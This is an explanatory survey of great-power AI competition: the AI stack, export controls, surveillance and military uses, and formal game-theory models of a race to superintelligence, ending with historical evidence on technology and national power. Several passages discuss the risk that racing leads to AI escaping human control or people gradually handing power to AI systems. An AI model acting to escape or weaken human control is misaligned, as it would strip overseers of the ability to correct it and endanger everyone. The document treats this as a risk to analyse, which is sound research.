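# Great-power competition over AI: markets, surveillance, military use and the idea of an existential race

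## What is being competed for, and by whom

States and companies compete to develop, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI), with the United States and China ahead of all other countries. Politicians, executives and journalists often call this competition "the AI race", but the phrase doesn't specify the goal. It may be a larger share of the world market, better means of watching a population, military advantage, or being first to develop a technology that would permanently settle the balance of power. A country can be ahead in one of these contests and behind in another.

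The governments competing over AI have no settled idea of what winning would mean. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes three competing views in Washington and Beijing. In the first, AI is a weapon to build early and guard closely, so a government that holds this view will restrict exports. In the second, AI is a resource like oil that brings its main seller wealth and quiet leverage, so a government will promote exports. In the third, access to AI is a bargaining chip used to tie other countries to a patron.

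*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though US officials also use the word for AI in general. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that many now expect AGI within a decade and a few maintain that it already exists.

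### The AI stack

AI products depend on layers of other products, which the industry calls the *AI stack*. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells these machines. The next layer is data centres full of these chips and the cloud services that rent them out, such as Amazon Web Services. This layer supplies *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Above it are the models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and at the top are applications, such as Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Claude.

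Lists of the layers vary a little with their purpose. In its July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, the White House asks companies to offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package, which adds data systems and security measures to the hardware, models and applications. NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, an account of a talk by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, includes energy as a layer.

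Almost no country can secure every layer for itself. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, puts the United States at about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 per cent and the European Union at around 5 per cent. China has about 90 per cent of the capacity to refine rare earths, minerals that electronics depend on. Control of one layer gives a country leverage over others. For example, ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can press the Dutch government to refuse licences for sales to China. *Export controls* are limits of this kind on selling listed goods, such as advanced chips, to listed countries or buyers.

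### The players

The American laboratories compete mainly with each other. Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that the race in Silicon Valley is about whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or Meta will win, while in Washington it is about whether the United States or China will. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) also describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

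The two governments depend on firms whose interests differ from theirs. According to Späth, private companies held 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Chip makers want customers everywhere, including in the rival country, and they also describe AI as a race. Huang has warned that the United States will lose to China unless it lifts its AI regulations, a view Chivvis thought "fairly self-interested".

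China's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Some of their systems are *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as the company's main objective, but this does not mean the Chinese state shares that goal. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

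Other countries buy from both sides. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy to offer, and India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have large populations. Few of them can train a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general models at a given date. Späth argues that they hardly need to, because open-weight models trail the frontier by three to six months and are good enough for most of what a state wants to do. In practice, these countries choose which supplier to depend on for each layer. AI Frontiers warns that they may have to pick one superpower as a patron if both restrict access to their best systems.

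### Four contests

| Contest | Prize | Main players | Finish line? | Is one side's gain the other's loss? | What would count as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Revenue, and influence over the systems and standards that others use | Chip makers, cloud firms and laboratories, with their governments behind them; buyer countries | None | Partly: suppliers fight over customers, but the market grows and buyers can mix | Most of the world running on one's own stack |
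| Surveillance | Power to track and censor a population; for exporters, sales and perhaps data | Governments as users; the firms that supply them | None | Mostly no at home; partly yes in exports | No agreed measure |
| Military use | Faster and better decisions, and weapons that work without a link to a pilot | Armed forces, arms makers, AI laboratories | None in peacetime | Largely yes, since military power is relative, though both lose from an accidental war | Deterring a war, or prevailing in one |
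| Existential race | Lasting dominance over every rival | US laboratories and the US government; China's part is in dispute | Yes: AGI or superintelligence | Yes, on the theory behind it; everyone loses if humans lose control of the AI | Arriving first and making the lead permanent |

The case for market share as a national goal rests on the idea that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, which, like electricity, raises productivity across many industries once they adapt to it. On that view, whoever supplies it gains influence as well as revenue. Kahl compares the largest AI companies to utilities, and he worries that countries which adopt Chinese models will also adopt Beijing's censorship. The White House order aims to have American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. The most concrete definition of victory comes from David Sacks, the White House "AI czar",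 whom Kahl and Mitre quote in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. He defines it as 80 per cent of the world using the American stack. The spread of AI through an economy or to other countries is called *diffusion*.

Surveillance fits the idea of a race least well. A government that installs facial recognition in its own cities takes nothing away from a rival. Competition begins when firms sell these systems abroad, as Chinese suppliers do in "smart city" and "safe city" programmes. Kahl fears that much of the data could flow back to Beijing. He also conceded to Chivvis that American AI could be used for propaganda or surveillance if its makers do not enforce their terms of service, so a supplier's nationality is an imperfect guide to how a buyer will use the product.

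In the military contest, Kahl expects AI to speed up every stage of fighting: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A *decision-support system*, such as the Pentagon's Maven, helps with interpreting and deciding by analysing data and proposing targets or actions to a human. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some drones in Ukraine fall between the two, since a pilot flies them until jamming cuts the link and they then steer themselves to the target. Much of this technology comes from civilian firms. China has a policy, *military-civil fusion*, of linking such firms and civilian research with its armed forces, which Kahl and Mitre regard as a structural advantage over slow US procurement.

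The existential race differs from the other three competitions in that its finish line comes from a theory about how AI will develop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this theory. In this theory, AI systems take over most AI research, so the laboratory with the best AI progresses fastest and even a small lead grows. The leader uses its lead to gain military capabilities, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defences that make its nuclear arsenal useless. It then has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and can force every rival AI programme to stop.

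A follower that takes the same path six months later stays six months behind however fast both move, but the gap in ability that those six months represent widens. The leader therefore has to disarm its rivals or block their path while that advantage lasts, so the theory holds only if take-off is fast and software can quickly be converted into usable force. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how these ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT and turned into a strategy of keeping China from reaching AGI first.

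### Two meanings of "existential"

People call this contest existential in two senses. In one, the winner can dictate the future of the nation that comes second, which gives governments a reason to hurry. In the other, racing could cause humanity to lose control of AI, whoever is ahead, which gives them a reason to slow down. The term *existential risk* usually has the second sense, and refers to the danger of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

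Amadori and colleagues call these two views the "dominance doctrine" and the "extinction doctrine". Adherents of both expect very powerful AI soon. They disagree only about whether the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. A third group, who hold the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the balance of power or ending civilisation, so they don't see the contest as existential in either sense.

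Someone can hold both fears at once, and in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the premises of the race should. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational actors that put survival first. But a rival that believes the same thing and sees itself losing has a motive to attack while it still can. The assumptions that justify racing therefore also give reason to expect a great-power war. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also risks loss of control, which requires the further premise that haste lowers safety. Rendall and colleagues defend that premise, warning of a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. They distinguish three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake, a war may start, or the AI may escape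 human control, the only one of the three without precedent in earlier arms races.

Politicians seldom make these distinctions when they use the word "existential." According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and then cut back restraints that might slow deployment. Treating the race as existential in the first sense can increase the danger in the second.

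### Several tracks or one technology

The Trump administration called its AI action plan of July 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Kahl replied in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, that the competition has no single finish line. He divides it into four domains: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into physical systems such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one domain does not automatically carry over into the others. US firms have a narrowing lead in models and a clearer one in computing infrastructure. China is strong in the physical domain. By Kahl's figures, it installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 35,000. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with each power leading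 in different areas.

His count of the tracks varies. Kahl and Mitre list five races, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Surveillance is not a separate track on either list and appears as part of the competition over the global stack. The exact number matters less than the claim that a lead in one track does not carry over to the others.

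Believers in a decisive technology deny that the competition has separate tracks. If AI can do the work of the best scientists and engineers, they reason, whoever has the best AI will soon have the best factories, drugs and missiles too. The writer Dan Wang met a casual form of this view at a San Francisco party, where someone told him to stop worrying about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it. Späth takes a middle position, arguing that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while all other states play a different game. This is in tension with his own finding that open models catch up within months, because the winner is unlikely to keep the prize to itself if rivals can copy it so soon.

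Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, has doubts about the same point. Wang argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence, so unless the advantage was decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the atomic monopoly lasted four years. But Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, points out that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, though much less clearly in the Cold War. Four years would also be ample time to gain a decisive advantage if AI improves as fast as the dominance doctrine supposes.

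Kahl's evidence is about current AI, while his opponents are making a prediction about AI that may come later. China's strength in robots shows that the tracks are separate now, but not that they will stay separate after AGI. His opponents' prediction, in turn, is not evidence that a lead at the frontier already decides the other contests.

### The evidence and its reach

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about prizes and rivals, but cannot establish that those assumptions are true. History shows how earlier technologies changed national power, but is a useful guide only to the extent that AI resembles them. Official texts record what governments and companies want others to think they are doing, which is worth comparing with what they fund. Trade and purchase records show who bought what, but seldom how the buyer used it. Battlefield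 reports give more direct evidence of use, but many come from armies and suppliers with an interest in the result. War games and experiments show how people or AI models choose in invented crises, where mistakes have no real consequences. Surveys measure what people believe about the race, and those beliefs can drive policy even when they are wrong.

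## Formal models of a race with one winner

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and philosophers use it to work out how much danger rivals will accept to be the first to build a decisive AI. Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, teams compete for a single prize that only one of them can win, and they can gain speed only by taking fewer precautions.

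### Safety against speed

The model has n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

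A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Since the teams are in the same position, let them all choose the same safety level, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon).

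- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The smaller μ is, the more closely the teams bunch together and the more a small step helps. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the AI succeeds with probability s and a team values its own success e more than a rival's. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
- If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

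At equilibrium the gain equals the loss. Cancelling ε leaves s × e/μ = 1/n, and so

s = μ/(n × e).

When this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams and μ = 0.5, if e = 1, s is 0.25 and the chance of a disaster is 75 per cent. If e = 0.5, s is 0.5 and the chance is 50 per cent. If e = 0.25, s is 1 and the chance is zero. The technology and the range of abilities are the same in all three cases. The only difference is how bad the teams think it is to come second. People who call the race existential, and tell a government that the nation will not survive a rival's victory, are telling it, in the model's terms, that e is close to 1.

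Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this attitude from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. People who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat. Officials who think the same way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it.

Enmity (e) is what a team loses by coming second divided by what it loses in a disaster. A government's e therefore falls if it fears its rival less or fears the technology more, and either change will make it more careful. The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, it is 90 per cent when e = 1 and 60 per cent even when e = 0.25.

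### What rivals know about each other

One might expect better information to calm a race, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nothing with teams that know their own capability and with teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everyone's |
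|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams have a reason to take more risks, and in this example even the strongest possible team stops short of complete safety. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. The smaller its lead, the more it has to cut its precautions before the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete.

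Lower enmity removes the danger entirely, as in the first example, only if the teams know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. If each team knows its own strength, the same fall in enmity (e) from 1 to 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster by just 10 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was realistic in 2013 because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Laboratories that release models and publish test scores now know much more about their own position and their rivals'.

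With public information, a close race is always more dangerous in this model than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changed that result by letting states wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, holds back unless it catches up. A capable state slightly behind a bitter enemy takes risks with safety because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the state catches up. The paper also found that safer technology can fail to make the race safer, since a state may respond by deploying a more powerful version than it would otherwise have risked.

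*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified AI race, players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also based their choices on what their opponent had done before. These results support the models' assumptions about motives, although players in a laboratory game have no real catastrophe to fear.

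### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, and he thought a lead was the best protection against it because a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to work on safety. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

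Armstrong's model partly supports him. With public information, the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But the model assigns each team's capability at random, and teams cannot increase it. If a country accelerates to lengthen its lead, its rival may accelerate too, which would leave the gap unchanged and give both less time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues identify further assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence, and the United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly could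 give a dictator in the United States the same power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing or will race. Together these suggest a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The top row of the table below uses their payoffs for such a game, where only the order of the payoffs matters. The other rows subtract an illustrative amount for the danger that racing creates for both sides.

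| Payoff to one side | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Any race costs each side 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Do the same as the rival |
| One racer costs each side 1.5, two cost each side 4 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

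In the middle row, a side does worse by racing alone than under mutual restraint, so neither wants to start, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is called a *trust dilemma*. Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They expect racing to create risks of war and loss of control, and to endanger the winner's own political system. In their view, rational states would choose mutual restraint if they could trust each other to keep to it.

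Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two rival states would race and when they would pause. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys, and one that pauses takes the greatest possible care. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe much worse than coming second. Both race if they fear second place more, especially when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

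Pausing is worthwhile under a wider range of conditions when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, or when the winner's advantage is smaller. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium seems limited now, but they think growing fear of uncontrolled AI is expanding it. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

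Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race that has already begun. If the rival is going to deploy its AI anyway and a disaster would strike both sides, a side does not protect itself by holding back. In the table, when the rival races, joining in improves a side's result by 2 points in both the top row (from 0 to 2) and the middle row (from −1.5 to 0.5). The shared danger lowers a side's result by the same amount whether or not it joins, so it cancels out of the comparison.

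Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AI despite an expected loss. He finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Smaller disasters would not be effective warnings, because the prize for winning would remain.

Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, came to the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study that Tan discusses, finding that restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. They modelled the decision to start racing, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so they disagree about whether restraint by one side would change what the other does. The result also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Tan's cancellation is exact only if a second racer adds none, and in the bottom row of the table it adds enough that holding back is the better choice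 even against a rival that races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, and each side can influence the other. Their case also rests on dangers besides disobedient AI. A ruler could use obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, rapid disruptions could break down institutions, and competition could lead people to gradually hand power to AI systems. They acknowledge a serious reply from supporters of racing, who can argue that researchers may need more capable systems to study, and to help with the work, before they can make such systems safe. If so, a slower race would slow safety research too.

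### Rivals who can watch and respond

Developers can repeatedly revise their choice between racing and pausing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms risk disaster whenever the more capable one is ahead of that research. Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, by a smaller amount, with its rival's. Both can therefore profit from advancing together without either having to win.

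The firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep pace with safety research without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose, for example, that racing together makes profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety research, and that moving ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster. Both firms would then be better off slowing down together if that risk were more than about 10 per cent a year. But each might still be tempted to pull ahead, so the risk must be higher still before racing stops being an equilibrium.

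In this model, openness reduces the danger. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks the pattern can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Openness helps here because rivals can use it to respond to a breach. Armstrong's teams learn about each other once and cannot respond later, so they can use the information only to decide when to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but profit-maximising firms care almost entirely about future income, while governments may care more about relative power.

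### Preventive war and sabotage

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. The simplest is defeat, since at most one side can win and it may not be the side that started the race. Another is loss of control, which becomes more likely because a race leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone.

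War could start in several ways. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power may let machines make part of the decision to launch. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. One of them may not know that the other has already broken into its computer systems.

Katzke and Futerman fear that a rival that sees itself losing might attack. This would be a *preventive war*, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this motive would be enough to start a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them starting a nuclear war over apparently harmless research.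 But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might persuade a government to take that risk again. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

The fear of preventive war therefore depends on leaders taking superintelligence very seriously. Leaders who don't believe in it have little reason to attack, but also little reason to guard against losing control of it.

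In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the great powers deter each other from making a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage or destroy the data centres of any power that tries. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

For such a threat to work, a state has to notice a bid for dominance in time, which is difficult if laboratories can hide their best systems. It also needs a way to stop the project. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and missile strikes on a nuclear power invite retaliation, so the rival may not believe the threat. Finally, states that show restraint must be able to expect that nobody will attack them, or they gain nothing by it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed changes that the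 scheme would need in order to deter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Both the case for racing and the fear of preventive war become much weaker if nuclear deterrence survives. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all worry that advanced AI could end it, for example by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The side that came second would then keep its ability to retaliate, and e in Armstrong's model would be well below 1.

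Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick to attack. They also say that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason for both sides to be less confident. If nobody can say what a superintelligence could do, nobody can be sure that it would bring dominance, and a government that raced to build one would be taking known risks for an advantage that may not exist.

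### How long a lead would last

The existential framing also depends on AI speeding up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think this may already have begun, because AI coding agents, which write software with little supervision, have become so important in AI engineering.

The use of these agents is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. AI can write a growing share of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research to the same extent, because experiments also need compute, which faster programming does not supply. A better test would be whether each generation of models arrives sooner than growth in compute and staff can explain.

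*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives equations for how far a follower would fall behind if research accelerated strongly. The scenario begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For the same amount of compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A laboratory at full speed takes 18 months to reach the end, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second.

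A follower three months behind on the same path would be only halfway up the scale when the leader finished, and one six months behind would be less than a third of the way up. These gaps are very large, but the leader would have only those three or six months to disarm or block its rivals.

Those months may not be enough. Sceptics such as Fearon point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Espionage could also shorten the gap. Coding agents are evidence about the speed of research, but not about either obstacle.

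Gan's scenario also shows how much a leading laboratory could slow down for safety and still finish first. A laboratory that halves the share of its compute that it spends on research, from 50 to 25 per cent, finishes after 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because its total compute keeps growing. A laboratory six months ahead of its rivals could accept this delay and still win, which is the kind of trade Aschenbrenner had in mind. But three laboratories coordinating to serve their joint interest would take 69 months, a delay of more than four years, which is far longer than a lead of a few months could cover. These results depend on an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents his results as an illustration, not an estimate.

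### More than one prize

A country that comes second to AGI may still sell chips, build robots or run the cheapest models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a defined goal, and that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, because the country that is behind can keep growing and may catch up. Armstrong's model includes no other contest in which the loser can do well. It can represent such contests only roughly, by making second place less bad, which lowers e.

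The same is true of gains that rivals can divide. If the winner gets two-thirds of the benefits of a successful AI and the loser gets one-third, second place is half as good as first, so e = 0.5. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster then falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A split of four to three gives e = 0.25 and removes the danger. Tan also recommends sharing the prize, along with making developers liable for unsafe deployment. But nobody could force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise to share, so the remedy is least reliable in the case that the existential framing describes.

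Most of these models also treat each competitor as a single player with one aim, although companies build frontier models and governments decide how to regulate them. In Gan's model, three laboratories race for commercial leadership, and no nation's survival is at stake. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. If full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the commercial contest before changing anything else eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common speed rule. If the chance is 25 per cent, it eliminates 69 per cent. Both shares are smaller if Gan's model first makes each laboratory bear all the danger it causes and then removes the contest. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to put half their compute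 into research. His result therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

Measures that slow domestic companies may also help a foreign rival. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every advance immediately cannot gain a lead, so they slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, foreign developers would read the publications too. A government that worries mainly about another country will therefore dislike such a measure, even though it eases competition at home.

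Bringing a country's AI companies together under its government reduces the number of teams in the race but can increase the enmity between those that remain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the United States race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. In Armstrong's formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Four laboratories with μ = 0.5 and a mild commercial rivalry of e = 0.25 have a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If they merge into two teams and their enmity stays the same, the danger disappears. If they become two hostile national programmes with e = 1, it rises to 75 per cent.

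## What earlier technologies show about national power

Formal models take the value of winning as given. History offers some evidence of how much countries have gained from being first, but the gains depend on the technology. Those who want a Manhattan Project for AGI compare AI to the atomic bomb. Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), compares it to electricity and gives governments nearly the opposite advice.

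### Inventing and adopting

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against the *leading-sector* theory, which holds that a technological revolution creates a few fast-growing industries, such as textiles or chemicals. The country whose firms make the breakthroughs has a near-monopoly in those industries for a while and converts its profits into power. A government that believes this will fund cutting-edge research and try to stop inventions from leaking abroad.

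In Ding's own theory, the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies. A country pulls ahead by spreading such a technology through its economy sooner and more widely than its rivals do, even if it didn't invent the technology.

Adoption depends on engineers in ordinary firms who can fit the technology to their own machines and problems. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "GPT skill infrastructure" (GPT stands for general-purpose technology). This infrastructure included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, during Britain's Industrial Revolution, and consisted of university degrees in computer science in the computer age.

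The two theories also differ about timing. In the leading-sector theory, the benefits come early, when the inventor has few competitors. Ding expects a general-purpose technology to take decades to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

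### The United States, Germany and Japan

Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions. The theories predict different winners in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the top chemists and dominated the chemical industry, so it should have gained the most according to the leading-sector theory. Instead, the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy.

Ding's explanation is the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. Machine tools cut metal so precisely that any copy of a part fits any copy of the product, so workers don't have to file each piece by hand. A mechanic who learned the technique in a gun factory could also use it to make sewing machines or bicycles, so one set of skills raised output in many industries. Even in chemicals, where Germans made more of the discoveries, Americans gained by applying basic processes widely. The New Yorker reported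 that, by Ding's count, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

That count is good evidence that a country can lead the world economy without making most of the inventions. It is weaker evidence that engineering skills explain the United States' lead, because the country also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, which would have made mass production worthwhile in any case.

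Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and under the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. One reviewer, the political scientist David Kang, offers a simpler explanation for why Japan did not catch up with the United States: it was too small. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the output per person to match America's total output. Ding replies that the proportion was about half, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 per cent of American output per person and 71 per cent of total output.

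Those two percentages cannot be based on the same measure, because a country with half another's population and 85 per cent of its output per person would produce about 43 per cent of its total output. The higher figure presumably reflects the strong yen of the time, so Kang has a point about size. But size does not explain why Japan stopped catching up in output per person. Kang blames a failure to reform, which kept growth at about 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019. His explanation and Ding's may both be right, since a country that puts off reform may also be slow to adopt computers.

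Kang thinks China is a stronger challenger because, with four times the American population, it needs only a quarter of the output per person to match the United States in total output. Ding objects that a large population also requires spending on welfare and internal security, which leaves less for power abroad. He considers the United States better placed to adopt AI widely because it has a broader base of software engineers and its firms make more use of computing. He thinks American policy focuses too much on keeping inventions from China, and that turning away Chinese students would shrink the pool of engineers that adoption depends on.

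### Theories made in hindsight

Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can use it to choose a policy without knowing in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology.

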